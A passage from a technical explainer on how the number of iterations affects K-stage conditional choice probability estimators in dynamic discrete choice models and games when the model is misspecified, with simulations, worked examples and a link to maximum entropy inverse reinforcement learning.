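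The factor C_n, the average mixed derivative of log Ψ, is no longer exactly zero. In the two-period example, the term that contains dV/dP still vanishes at the model's solution, by the zero-derivative property. This leaves the difference between the share of people who go on and the model's probability of going on. That difference is now of order n^(−r), and so is C_n. The product of C_n and the error in P_0 is of order n^(−2r), which is negligible beside the other terms, so the error in P_0 drops out of the expansion in the limit.

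Later rounds could still cause trouble if the errors in the choice probabilities built up. A first-order expansion of the update gives

P_K − P∗ ≈ Ψ_θ (θ_K − θ∗) + Ψ_P (P_(K−1) − P∗) + Ψ_f (f_n − f∗).

Ψ_P is zero at the solution, so the update removes the old error in P to first order. The new error comes only from θ_K and f_n, which are both within order n^(−r) of their limits. P_1 is therefore as good a starting point as P_0, and the same argument applies to K = 2, K = 3, and so on.

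The bias comes from g(θ∗, P∗), which compares the recorded choices with the model's predictions, and from f_n if the model of the transitions is wrong. Every round uses the same recorded choices and the same f_n, so every round has the same bias. As conjectured, the model also affects P_1 and every later P, but near the solution θ hardly depends on P. The first round already applies the softmax, the reward formula and the discount factor to today's choices.

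### How the bias compares with the noise

When δ is above 1/2, the estimate approaches θ∗ at the usual rate of 1/√n. The bias is negligible compared with the noise, and the large-sample distribution is the same as if the model were right.

At δ = 1/2 the rate and the variance are still the usual ones, but the distribution has the wrong centre.

When δ is below 1/2, the estimate approaches θ∗ only at the rate n^(−δ). The estimation error multiplied by n^δ converges to a constant, because the noise is negligible compared with the bias.

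The following table shows the bias divided by the standard error in the two-period example. In each row, the model's error is 10 percentage points at n = 100 and shrinks from there at the rate n^(−δ).

| δ | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 6.9 |

In the middle row, the error is about as large as the noise, which makes it hard to detect but still large enough to distort the results. With a bias of 1.5 standard errors, a 95 per cent confidence interval contains the true θ only about 68 per cent of the time, and raising K does not improve this coverage.

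The theorem shows only that the effect of K is negligible compared with the bias, and when δ is small the bias may be many standard errors. The difference between one round and two is of order n^(−2δ), which is larger than the standard error for large enough n if δ is below 1/4. Two researchers who chose different values of K could then report significantly different estimates, although both estimates would be much further from the truth than from each other.

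### Simulations with the bus engine

Bugni and Ura tested the theorem on a small version of Rust's model, with 20 mileage levels and a discount factor of 0.9999. Replacing the engine costs 1, and keeping it costs 0.05 times the mileage level x. After each month the owner keeps the engine, x rises by one level with probability 0.75 and otherwise stays the same. They generated 20,000 data sets at each sample size (200, 500 and 1,000) and estimated the parameters with K equal to 1, 2, 3 and 10. They focused on the running-cost parameter, whose true value is 0.05.

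They did this once with a correct model and then with each of the three kinds of error. In the main design, the true cost of keeping the engine also includes 0.025 n^(−δ) x², which the researcher leaves out. This error is not always slight. At the highest mileage, where the researcher's formula gives a cost of 1, the omitted term with δ = 1/2 adds 0.71 when n = 200 and 0.32 when n = 1,000. In the second design, a share 1/√n of the owners have a cost parameter of −0.05, so their running costs fall with mileage. In the third, the owners choose with a τ of 10/√n.

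The table gives √n times the bias for δ = 1/2, when the researcher fits the model by minimising the unweighted squared distance between the recorded frequencies and Ψ.

| Model's error | n = 200, K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 10 | n = 1,000, K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| omitted x² term | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
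| second type of owner | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| slight irrationality | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

In the second row, a scaled bias of 0.50 at n = 200 means that the average estimate of the running-cost parameter is 0.085, and the second round lowers it to 0.080. The other rows suggest that this improvement comes from removing an upward error caused by noise in the starting frequencies, not from correcting the model. At n = 200, the second round lowers the scaled bias by between 0.06 and 0.08 in every row, including the first, where the model needs no correction. When the omitted x² term also pushes the estimate up, removing the noise error brings the estimate closer to the truth. When the model's error pushes the estimate down, the two errors partly cancel, so removing the upward one makes the total bias larger.

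At n = 1,000 the noise in the frequencies is smaller, and the second round changes the scaled bias by only 0.01. Bugni and Ura attribute the differences at small n to the higher-order terms that Kasahara and Shimotsu analysed for a correct model. The bias that remains after the second round comes from the model's error, and eight more rounds do not change it. In the third row, this bias arises because the estimation gives the average of two kinds of owner. At n = 200, 7.1 per cent of the owners have a parameter 0.10 lower than the rest, which lowers the population average by 0.0071. Multiplying this by √200 gives the scaled bias of 0.10.

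The simulations also agree with the theorem for other values of δ. At δ = 1, the results are almost the same as with a correct model. At δ = 1/3, with the x² term omitted and K = 2, the bias shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, so √n times the bias rises from 0.90 at n = 200 to 1.30 at n = 1,000. The bias times n^(1/3) stays near 0.4, and one round gives nearly the same figures as ten.

Bugni and Ura recommend K = 1 because further rounds take computation and leave the large-sample distribution unchanged. That is sound advice for a researcher whose only reason to iterate is a suspicion that the model is wrong, but it is less convincing as a general rule. In simulations with a correct model, Aguirregabiria and Mira found that a second round made the estimates much more precise, even in relatively large samples. A second round is usually worth running if the starting frequencies are noisy. The hope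 that two errors will cancel is also a poor reason to stop at K = 1, because the researcher doesn't know the sign of the model's error.

### Weights change the bias, but nobody knows the best ones

A researcher can also fit Ψ to the recorded choices without maximum likelihood, by minimising the squared distance between the recorded frequencies and Ψ(θ, P_(K−1)), with a matrix W that sets how much weight each state and action receives. Bugni and Ura prove that, once W is fixed, K does not affect the large-sample distribution of these minimum distance estimators either. Maximum likelihood has the same large-sample distribution as the minimum distance estimator with one particular W.

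Unlike K, W does affect the bias. Suppose for simplicity that the transition probabilities are known. Let b be the list of gaps between the true choice probabilities and P∗, and let G be the list of derivatives of the model's choice probabilities with respect to θ. Then the bias is

(Gᵀ W G)⁻¹ Gᵀ W b,

which is the coefficient from a weighted regression of b on G. The estimator adjusts θ to imitate the model's error as closely as it can, and W determines which parts of the error it tries hardest to imitate.

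In the two-period example, G is 0.178 for the choice in period 1 and 0.197 for the choice in period 2. Suppose again that 1 percentage point too many people go on in period 1. The bias is 0.030 with the maximum likelihood weights, 0.025 with equal weights, 0.056 with nearly all the weight on period 1, and close to zero with nearly all the weight on period 2. Putting the weight on period 2 works only because the error is in period 1. If the model were right about period 1 and wrong by 1 point about period 2, the same weights would give a bias of 0.051.

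Ignoring period 1 also discards information, which raises the standard error by almost half. If the error in period 1 is 1 point, this loss outweighs the reduction in bias until the sample reaches about 5,200 people. The usual way to balance the two is to minimise the mean squared error, the variance plus the square of the bias. At δ = 1/2, Bugni and Ura show that the inverse of S + b bᵀ is a best choice of W, where S is the covariance matrix of the recorded frequencies. The researcher can estimate S but not b. The obvious estimate of b is the difference between the recorded frequencies and the fitted probabilities, but at δ = 1/2 the noise in that difference remains as large as b however many observations there are. When δ is above 1/2, b no longer matters and the inverse of S is the best choice.

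Some errors can't be corrected by any choice of weights. If b is proportional to G, the regression returns the same coefficient for every W, because the model's error is indistinguishable from a different value of θ. A slightly wrong discount factor can have this effect, as when an observer with the wrong β fitted Alice's choices at two distances perfectly but still got her values wrong.

In the bus simulations, the choice of weights made only a modest difference. With the x² term omitted, n = 1,000 and K = 2, equal weights give a scaled bias of 0.45 and a scaled mean squared error of 0.28. The maximum likelihood weights and the variance-minimising weights both give 0.49 and 0.30. When the model is correct, equal weights give the larger scaled mean squared error, 0.06 compared with 0.05. In the other two designs, the biases under the three sets of weights agree to two decimals at this sample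 size.

*Minimizing sensitivity to model misspecification* (Bonhomme and Weidner, 2022) gives a method that does not require knowing b. It adjusts the estimate to minimize the worst mean squared error over all processes within a chosen distance of the model. The researcher has to judge only how wrong the model might be, not in which direction.

### Many rounds

The theorem holds for each fixed K as n grows, but Bugni and Ura point out that it does not extend to letting K grow without limit. The remainder might vanish more slowly for larger K, and the iterations might not converge at all. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2008), in *Sequential Estimation of Structural Models with a Fixed Point Constraint*, showed that the iterations converge if the model is right, the derivative is zero, and the starting point is close enough to the limit.

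If the iterations converge, their limit is Rust's nested fixed point estimator, whose bias can be found without iterating. The derivative of its likelihood at θ∗ is again g(θ∗, P∗), because P′(θ) = Ψ_θ at the model's solution. Under the usual regularity conditions, expanding that likelihood gives the same leading term as for K = 1. So for small errors of this kind, solving the person's whole decision problem exactly should leave the same first-order bias as a single round that starts from raw frequencies.

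## What does iterating do when the choice model stays wrong?

Under global misspecification, the model's error stays the same size however much data arrives. If a person discounts the future by half and the observer assumes no discounting, a longer record doesn't narrow the gap. Bugni and Ura's theorem does not cover this case, and they regard the general problem as mostly intractable, but the two-period example is small enough to solve exactly.

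### The value an estimator settles on

What does maximum likelihood estimate when the model is false? White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave the standard answer. Let f(y) be the true probability of an outcome y, and m(y; θ) the probability that the model gives it. As the record grows, the average log-likelihood approaches

Σ_y f(y) log m(y; θ) = Σ_y f(y) log f(y) − Σ_y f(y) log [ f(y)/m(y; θ) ].

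The first sum on the right does not contain θ. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth, which is never negative and is zero only if the model reproduces f exactly. With unlimited data, maximising the likelihood therefore means minimising this divergence, and the minimising θ is called the pseudo-true parameter. It equals the true parameter if the model is right. The estimate still converges to it when the model is wrong, but White warns that it may not be the quantity the researcher is after. White also showed that a wrong model invalidates the usual significance tests, and derived replacements that allow for the error. These tests correctly account for the noise around the pseudo-true parameter, but they do not move the estimate closer to the truth.

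In the two-period example, a person either stops or gives up 1 unit of reward to reach a choice between A, worth θ, and B, worth nothing. Suppose the true θ is 1 and the person's discount factor is 0.5, but the observer assumes it is 1. The observer has unlimited data, with equal numbers of decisions from the two periods. Reaching period 2 is worth log(1 + e), or 1.313, but the person counts only half of that, so they go on with probability logistic(0.657 − 1), or 0.415. In period 2 they have no later rewards to discount, and they pick A with probability 0.731.

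No value of θ fits both numbers. A θ of 1 matches the choices in period 2 but predicts that 57.8 per cent of people go on, when only 41.5 per cent do. Matching the choices in period 1 requires a θ of about −0.07, which would make A slightly worse than B. The maximum likelihood estimate is 0.669, where the model predicts that 52.1 per cent go on and that 66.1 per cent of those choosing in period 2 pick A. Both predictions are wrong, but the divergence, added over the two decisions, is 0.034, compared with 0.053 at the true θ. The wrong reward has a higher likelihood than the right one because it makes up for part of the mistake about discounting.

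The compromise also depends on which decisions are recorded. If the observer sees period 2 only for people who chose to go on, period 1 supplies most of the data and pulls the estimate down to 0.482. Under a correct model, the estimate would be 1 with either record.

### A different limit for each K

The first round of the K-stage method takes P_0 from the recorded choices, so P_0 is 0.731. It then looks for the θ that solves

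P_0 × (0.415 − logistic(P_0 θ + H(P_0) − 1)) + 0.731 − logistic(θ) = 0.

The first round gives an estimate of 0.654. Updating the assumed probability of A to logistic(0.654), or 0.658, and fitting again gives 0.670. The third round gives 0.669, and later rounds stay there. Each estimate is a pseudo-true parameter for its own round, because each round minimises the divergence over a different set of predictions. The first round uses the predictions Ψ(θ, P) with P fixed at 0.731, and the second fixes P at 0.658.

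When the model was right, the zero-derivative property prevented these differences. The derivative of V with respect to P is θ minus the log-odds of P. The recorded choices have log-odds of 1, but the first-round θ is 0.654, so the derivative at the recorded choices is −0.346. The derivative is still zero at the model's solution for the fitted θ, but the first round starts from the recorded choices, which are not that solution.

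The first round's predictions fit the data slightly better than the limit does, with a divergence of 0.032 instead of 0.034. The better fit comes from an inconsistency. The observer values period 2 as though people will pick A 73.1 per cent of the time, but predicts that they will pick it 65.8 per cent of the time. Iterating removes the inconsistency but makes the fit slightly worse.

If the iterations converge, they converge to Rust's estimator even when the choice model is wrong. Aguirregabiria and Mira's proof uses the zero derivative only at the final pair, where P = Ψ(θ, P), and the derivative is zero there regardless of how the choices were made. So a researcher who iterates to convergence gets White's pseudo-true parameter, or another stationary point of the likelihood if it has several.

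Convergence is less certain when the choice model stays wrong. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2012) bound the fraction of the distance to the limit that remains after each round. For a correct model of a single decision-maker, that fraction is close to zero near the limit when the sample is large. A lasting error in the model adds an amount that does not shrink with more data. In the example, the distance from the limit is 0.0148 after one round, 0.0011 after two and 0.0001 after three, so each round removes about 93 per cent of the remaining distance, even with unlimited data.

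Near the limit in this example, the fraction of the distance to the limit that remains after each round is smaller than the gap between the recorded and predicted shares of people who go on. That gap can't exceed 1, so iterations that start close enough always converge. In a model with many states and a poor fit, the fraction could in principle be above 1, so convergence isn't guaranteed.

### How much K matters

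In the case just described, iterating helps a little, moving the estimate from 0.654 to 0.669, closer to the true value of 1. It makes the estimate worse when the person does not discount and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.5. More people then go on than the observer expects, so the observer overestimates θ. The estimate is 1.275 after the first round and rises to 1.291 in the limit, further from the true value.

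| True discount factor | Assumed | K = 1 | K = 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.654 | 0.670 | 0.669 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9285 | 0.9291 | 0.9291 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.275 | 1.290 | 1.291 |

The mistake about discounting is five times as large in the first row as in the second. The bias at the limit is 0.331 in the first row and 0.071 in the second, so it grows roughly in proportion to the mistake. The difference between one round and the limit is 0.0148 and 0.0006 respectively, a ratio of about 26, so it grows roughly with the square of the mistake. If the true factor were 0.99, the bias would be about 0.007 and the effect of K would be less than 0.00001.

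The effect of K is proportional to the square of the model's error because K affects the estimate only through the assumed P. In the first row, P moves from 0.731 in the first round to 0.661 at the limit. The size of this change is proportional to the bias, and so to the model's error. θ's response to a given change in P is also proportional to the error, since with a perfect fit θ would not respond to a small change. The effect of K is the product of these two factors. Bugni and Ura's proof contains the same product, which they could neglect because both factors shrink with n. Here neither factor shrinks, but their product is still small compared with the bias when the error is moderate.

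A square has the same sign whichever way the error goes, and iterating raises the estimate in all three rows. The main reason is that a small rise in θ raises the value of period 2 by P times that amount, so the fit weights period 1 choices in proportion to P. When too few people go on, the observer lowers θ, which lowers the updated P. The choices that lowered θ then get less weight, and θ recovers slightly. When too many people go on, θ and P both rise, the choices that raised θ get more weight, and θ rises again. Whether a further round helps therefore depends on the sign of the bias, which the researcher does not know.

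This example has only one future decision. The constants could be much larger in other models, particularly one like the bus problem, where the discount factor is 0.9999. The squared relationship should still hold for small enough errors, because it follows from the zero derivative, but the errors might then have to be very small.

### When every K gives the same answer

So far the observer has fixed the cost of going on at 1. Suppose instead that the observer estimates the cost along with θ, but still wrongly assumes that a person with a discount factor of 0.5 does not discount. The observer now has two unknowns to fit to two choice probabilities. The period 2 choices give a θ of exactly 1, from which the observer calculates that period 2 is worth 1.313. A cost of 1.657 then gives the observed 41.5 per cent of people going on, so the model fits both probabilities exactly.

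Every further round returns the same numbers. The update computes Ψ(θ, P_0) at the fitted parameters, and since the fit is perfect, the result is P_0 again. Every later round therefore solves the same problem as the first. This holds exactly for any finite record in which each action occurs at least once in each state, provided that the starting probabilities are the raw frequencies and the reward is flexible enough to match them.

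If the observer starts from smoothed frequencies or a guess, one extra round can change the cost estimate. With a P_0 of 0.631, the first round still fits both observed shares perfectly, but it undervalues period 2 and puts the cost at 1.633. The updated P is 0.731, the second round puts the cost at 1.657, and nothing changes after that.

A softmax model with an unrestricted reward can always fit this well. Norets and Takahashi (2013), in *On the surjectivity of the mapping between utilities and choice probabilities*, proved the corresponding result for any distribution of the shocks that has a density. For any set of action probabilities that are all above zero, some set of utilities produces them. With two actions, raising the utility of one from very low to very high moves its probability continuously from near 0 to near 1, so some utility produces each value in between. With more actions,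 all the probabilities have to match at the same time, and the proof needs a theorem from topology.

In a dynamic model, the utilities in this theorem are the values Q(s,a), which include future rewards. The researcher gets the immediate rewards from them by subtracting the discounted value of what comes next, using whatever discount factor the model assumes. A wrong discount factor changes the resulting rewards but never prevents a fit. Bugni and Ura therefore cite the result as showing that models of this kind are necessarily correctly specified in the econometric sense.

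Norets and Takahashi also conclude that if the utilities are unrestricted, an observer who knows the choice probabilities exactly still learns nothing about the distribution of the shocks, beyond the assumption that it has a density. An observer who assumes Gumbel shocks when they are really normal can therefore fit every choice probability and never discover the mistake.

A perfect fit also doesn't make the reward right. In the example, the fitted cost is too high by 0.657, which is exactly the half of period 2's value that the person ignores and the observer counts. This error matters as soon as something changes. Suppose option A's reward rises from 1 to 2. The true share of people who go on rises from 41.5 to 51.6 per cent, but the fitted model predicts a rise to 61.5 per cent, about twice the true increase. Rawat and Rust describe predicting the effects of changes without close historical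 precedent as one of the main uses of these models, and past data would not reveal this error.

Most applied models are far less flexible than this. In Bugni and Ura's version of the bus problem, the researcher fits two reward parameters to 20 replacement probabilities, one for each mileage level, so the model can fit poorly. Adding parameters reduces the misfit, which reduces the effect of K but not necessarily the bias. So it is risky to treat agreement between K = 1 and K = 10 as a sign that the model is sound. When the cost was free to vary, the two agreed perfectly, but the estimated cost was still wrong by two-thirds.

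### Is one round safer?

Distrust of the choice model is a natural reason to stop at K = 1. The first round values the future using people's recorded behavior, while later rounds use the model's predictions of their behavior. If the model is wrong about people, relying on the recorded behavior seems better.

The discounting examples give this argument little support. In all of them the first round used the true probability of picking A, but its estimate was closer to the truth than the limit only when the person discounted less than the observer assumed. To calculate the value of the future, the observer has to combine recorded behaviour with a discount factor, a reward formula and a distribution of shocks, and a mistake in any of these three affects every round.

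A fairer test uses a model that is wrong only about future choices. Suppose the person doesn't discount, the cost is 1 and the true θ is 1. The observer correctly assumes the first two but doesn't know θ. But temptation makes the person choose in period 2 as though B were worth 0.5 more than it really is, so they pick A with probability logistic(0.5), or 0.622, instead of 0.731. In period 1 they foresee this and judge period 2 by what it is really worth to them.

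This example is about as favourable to K = 1 as any could be. The average shock to the chosen option depends only on the choice probabilities, so the formula P_0 θ + H(P_0) gives exactly the right value for period 2 at the true θ. That value is 1.285, a little below the 1.313 that someone without the temptation would get. In this example, 57.1 per cent of people go on.

With equal numbers of decisions from both periods, one round still gives a θ of 0.647, and the limit is 0.652. The estimate was wrong even though the first round used real future behaviour, and iterating brought it very slightly closer to the truth. The first round uses the period 2 choices in two ways. It uses them to value the future, which is correct here, and it also fits the softmax to them, which treats the temptation as evidence of a lower θ. This fitting causes nearly all the error, and it happens in every round.

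If the observer distrusts the period 2 choices, they can estimate θ from period 1 alone and use period 2 only to supply P_0. One round then recovers the true value of 1 exactly. A second round replaces the observed 0.622 with the model's prediction of 0.731, which overvalues period 2 for any given θ and lowers the estimate to 0.962, where it stays. So the argument for K = 1 is correct when the observer fits θ only to choices that the model describes properly and takes later behaviour from the data. Even then, the advantage is second order in the model's error. If the temptation is 1 instead of 0.5, the limit is 0.832, so doubling the model's error makes the loss of accuracy from iterating a little over four times as large.

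These conditions are hard to meet in practice. The researcher has to know which choices the model gets wrong and have enough data to measure them accurately, because noise in P_0 does the most harm in the first round. In a problem with no last period, such as bus engine replacement, there may be no separate set of later choices to leave out. Each month's decision to keep or replace an engine is a current choice the model has to fit, and also part of the future the owner was considering the month before.

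## Which choice models make the number of iterations matter?

K has mattered little so far because of the zero-derivative property. That property holds only if the model assumes that people's future choices will be the best ones by the standard they use today to value the future. If the model assumes otherwise, a small change in the assumed future probabilities P changes the value of the future proportionally. The estimate of θ can then depend on K even in large samples and when the model is right.

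The property belongs to the assumed model, so it still holds when an observer fits the standard model to someone with poor self-control, as in the temptation example. It fails when the observer builds poor self-control into the model.

### Choosers who break the condition

This no longer holds in a game with several players, because the other players choose for their own benefit. Suppose a firm's profit changes by θ if its competitor is also in the market, which happens with probability P. The firm's expected profit then contains the term Pθ, whose derivative with respect to P is θ, and the competitor has no reason to choose the P that is best for the firm.

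Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, breaks the condition for a single person. Suppose that in the two-period example, A now brings θ at once and a cost d one period later. In period 2, the person gives the delayed cost a weight b below 1 and picks A with log-odds θ − bd. In period 1, both the reward and the cost are still in the future, so the person weights them equally and values period 2 at P(θ − d) + H(P). The derivative with respect to P is θ − d minus the log-odds of P, or −(1 − b)d. If d is 1 and b is 0.5, each extra percentage point in the probability of A lowers the value of period 2 by 0.005, so in period 1 the person would give up a little reward to make A less likely in period 2.

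That calculation assumes that the person foresees the temptation. Someone who doesn't foresee it expects to pick A with log-odds θ − d, and the derivative is again zero there. But then the recorded frequencies are the wrong starting point for the estimator, because they measure what the person did in period 2, not what they expected to do.

The condition also fails if the randomness in people's choices is error that they foresee. Period 2 is then worth only Pθ, without the entropy term H(P), and the derivative with respect to P is θ. If θ is 1, misjudging P by 1 percentage point changes the value of period 2 by 0.01, about forty times as much as in the standard model.

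### Iterating can make the bias smaller or larger

The error-prone chooser shows how a non-zero derivative affects an estimate when the model is also slightly wrong. If the cost of going on and the true θ both stay at 1, the model predicts that 43.3 per cent of people go on and that 73.1 per cent of those choosing in period 2 pick A. The table gives the bias in the estimate of θ when one of these predictions is 1 percentage point too low and the observer has unlimited data, with equal numbers of decisions from the two periods.

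| Model's error | K = 1 | K = 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point more people go on | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1 point more people pick A | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

Iterating removes about a tenth of the bias in the first row and adds about a tenth in the second. In the standard model, an error of 1 point in the share going on made the effect of K only about 0.00005. In the error-prone model, halving the error halves both the bias and the effect of K, so the effect stays at about a tenth of the bias however small the error becomes. C in the earlier expansion is no longer close to zero, so an error in P_0 affects θ as directly as the model's error does. Bugni and Ura's theorem therefore does not cover this model.

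The estimates in both rows of the table move by similar amounts as K rises, but one moves towards the truth and the other away from it. An observer who doesn't know which prediction is wrong can't tell the two cases apart, so a moving estimate is not evidence that iterating is correcting the model.

The limit is also no longer the maximum likelihood estimate, because θ now affects today's choices through future behaviour and the method ignores that effect.

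### When the iterations converge

When Ψ_P is not zero, each update carries part of the old error in P forward. Refitting θ partly cancels it, because the new θ absorbs whatever part of the error looks like a change in θ. Let P̂ be the value at which the iterations would settle. Close to it, Kasahara and Shimotsu show that

P_K − P̂ ≈ M Ψ_P (P_(K−1) − P̂),

where M keeps only what is left over after a weighted regression on Ψ_θ. An eigenvector of MΨ_P is a pattern of errors that a round rescales without changing its shape, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. After K rounds, the factor is λ^K, which shrinks to zero only if λ is smaller than 1 in absolute value. The iterations converge from any nearby starting point if every eigenvalue meets this condition. If one of them doesn't, almost any starting error contains a little of the corresponding pattern, and each round enlarges it.

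In the error-prone example, the only non-zero eigenvalue is about −0.11. Each round reverses the sign of the error and shrinks it by about nine tenths, so the result of the second round is already close to the limit.

Refitting θ helps less when the model has many states and few parameters, because few patterns of error then look like a change in θ. Kasahara and Shimotsu simulated a market in which three firms repeatedly decide whether to operate, using a model with 72 choice probabilities and two unknown parameters. The largest eigenvalues of MΨ_P and Ψ_P were very similar. When competition was strong, an eigenvalue of Ψ_P fell below −1 and the iterations failed to converge. The negative sign is consistent with how firms compete. If the assumed probabilities put too many firms in the market, too many stay out in response, and the next round overshoots in the other direction.

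Kasahara and Shimotsu propose moving only part of the way at each update, by replacing Ψ with Ψ^α P^(1−α) for some α between 0 and 1. This leaves the solution unchanged and turns an eigenvalue λ of Ψ_P into αλ + 1 − α. With α at 0.5, an eigenvalue of −1.5 becomes −0.25, and the overshooting dies out. Smaller steps don't correct an error that grows steadily in one direction. An eigenvalue of 1.5 becomes 1.25, and no α above zero can bring it below 1.

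### A correct model that converges to the wrong answer

In *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010) constructed an example of steady growth. In each period, two firms simultaneously decide whether to be active. If both are active, each firm's profit changes by θ, which lies between −10 and −1. The private shocks are almost uniformly distributed, so each firm is active with probability 1 + θP, where P is the probability that the other firm is active. If θ is −2, each firm is active a third of the time.

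Suppose the observer's model is exactly right, but sampling noise gives starting frequencies of 0.33 for one firm and 0.34 for the other. Working through Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's equations from there gives these estimates:

| Round | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of θ | −1.98 | −1.97 | −1.78 | −1.25 | −1.01 |
| Gap between the firms' probabilities | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

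If the observer slightly overestimates one firm's probability of being active, the other firm's best response is to reduce its own probability by twice the error. The gap between the two firms therefore doubles in each of the first few rounds. Refitting θ can't close the gap, because θ affects both firms alike. The process settles with one firm active 79 per cent of the time, the other 21 per cent, and θ equal to −1.

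The iterations reach −1 for every true θ between −10 and −1, unless the two starting frequencies are exactly equal, which becomes less likely as the record grows. Trying other starting points would not reveal the error. Reversing the order of the firms gives another stable solution with the same θ and nearly the same likelihood, so the researcher may conclude that the estimate is unique. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler also report that, in a more realistic entry game, the iterations converged to wrong values in three of the five equilibria they tried.

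Aguirregabiria and Marcoux (2021), in *Imposing equilibrium restrictions in the estimation of dynamic discrete games*, find that games always have some samples in which the iterations don't converge. They also find that discarding these samples, as a researcher might do in the hope of detecting trouble, creates selection bias in the remaining estimates.

### The variance in games, and two repairs

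The one-round estimate in the table was good, and with enough data the estimate after any fixed number of rounds is also good. Bugni and Bunting (2022), in *On the iterated estimation of dynamic discrete choice games*, prove this by holding the number of rounds, K, fixed while the sample grows. Sampling noise then becomes so small that doubling it a fixed number of times does little harm. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler take the limits in the other order, iterating to convergence on each sample, as a researcher with one data set would.

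The variance of the estimate depends on which fixed K is used. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007) extended the K-stage method to games in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* and showed that, under some conditions, iterating to convergence gives a lower variance than stopping after one round. Bugni and Bunting found that this does not hold in general. They computed the large-sample variance for a market with two firms under three sets of true parameter values. The table gives n times the variance of the estimated effect of a competitor's entry.

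| Parameter values | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 20 | Best weights, any K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first set | 122.0 | 107.1 | 103.6 | 99.2 | 89.3 |
| second set | 84.2 | 85.8 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 82.5 |
| third set | 90.4 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 89.5 | 84.2 |

The variance falls with K in the first row, rises in the second and fluctuates in the third. The last column is for a minimum distance estimator. Bugni and Bunting prove that if the last round uses variance-minimising weights, the result is the same for every K. They explain that one round with the right weights already uses the sample efficiently, and further rounds only reprocess it. Their theorem assumes a correct model, but in the expansion behind it the recorded frequencies enter the same way at every K, which suggests that a small error in the model would also bias every round equally.

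The best weights depend on Ψ_P, which the researcher has to estimate, and in a small sample using the estimated weights can raise the variance instead of lowering it. With the second set of parameter values and 500 observations, the simulated variance at K = 1 was 111 with the estimated best weights and 87 with the ordinary pseudo-likelihood. At K = 20, the weighted estimator had the lower variance, 85 compared with 93.

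Dearing and Blevins instead change the update so that its derivative is zero again. In place of Ψ(θ, P), they take a step like those of Newton's method towards the solution of P = Ψ(θ, P). With a single probability, the new update is

P − (P − Ψ(θ, P)) / (1 − Ψ_P),

where Ψ_P comes from the previous round and stays fixed during the search for θ. At the solution, the derivative of this expression with respect to P is 1 − (1 − Ψ_P)/(1 − Ψ_P), or zero. If Ψ_P is already zero, the update reduces to the original Ψ. Dearing and Blevins carry out the steps on the values of the actions instead of on their probabilities, but this change of variable only makes the computation easier. A value can be any number, whereas a Newton step in probabilities can land above 1 or below 0.

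They tested both updates on a simulated market with five firms and 160 states, drawing 1,000 samples for each strength of competition and allowing up to 100 rounds. When the competition parameter was 1, both methods worked well. At 2.5, with 1,600 markets, the original iterations failed to converge in 612 of the 1,000 samples. At 4, they never converged, and their estimates clustered around 2.6. The new iterations converged every time, with estimates centred on the true value, and three rounds gave nearly all the benefit. These changes make the choice of K less important when the model is right, but they do not improve the model of the firms.

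### People who adapt to the system learning from them

A person who knows that a system is learning from their choices is in a game with it. Suppose Alice is tempted to open a page about donuts, but expects a recommendation system to show her more such pages afterwards. Let q be the share of donut pages that will follow, and U(q) the value to her of that mix. The value of opening the page includes U(q), so it changes with q at the rate U′(q). If the system will show the mix she likes best, U′(q) is zero. A system that is still learning her tastes can't be relied on to show that mix, and a system designed to maximise clicks may not be optimising for it.

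Therefore, if an observer includes this anticipation in the choice model, the zero derivative no longer applies, and errors about how Alice expects the system to respond affect the estimate of her tastes to first order. The number of iterations, K, can then matter, and the iterations may diverge if her choices and the system's responses depend strongly on each other. Iterating also brings the assumed probabilities closer to an equilibrium in which Alice predicts the system correctly, which may be unrealistic because few people know how a recommendation system works. In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, Aguirregabiria and Magesan study games in which players can have wrong beliefs about each other, and derive a test of whether the beliefs are right.

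An observer could ignore the anticipation and fit the standard model for a single person. K would then make little difference if the model's error was moderate. But if Alice skips donut pages she would have enjoyed, to keep them from filling her screen, the observer will underestimate how much she likes donuts, whatever the value of K.

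## Does the result carry over to inverse reinforcement learning?

The result carries over to one kind of IRL, maximum entropy IRL, without further proof. Kang's equivalence theorem shows that the chooser in maximum entropy IRL is the same model as the econometricians' chooser with Gumbel shocks, so Bugni and Ura's theorem covers both. The theorem requires a single person, finitely many states and actions, a known discount factor, and a reward formula whose few parameters can be identified from the choices. The researcher also has to refit those parameters K times to the same recorded choices, and the model's error has to be small.

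Few IRL researchers work this way. Their algorithms contain loops too, but in most of them the number of passes isn't K, and some lack the zero derivative that makes K harmless.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where one feature might be distance walked. As Rawat and Rust describe it, each step of Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm has three parts:

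1. The backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation for the current θ, which gives the choice probabilities P.
2. The forward pass starts from the distribution of starting states, d_0, and moves it forward using d_(t+1)(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a d_t(s) P(a|s) p(s′|s,a). The sum of β^t d_t(s) P(a|s) φ(s,a) over all steps, states and actions is the predicted feature total.
3. The gradient is the observed feature total minus the predicted one, and θ moves a short distance in that direction.

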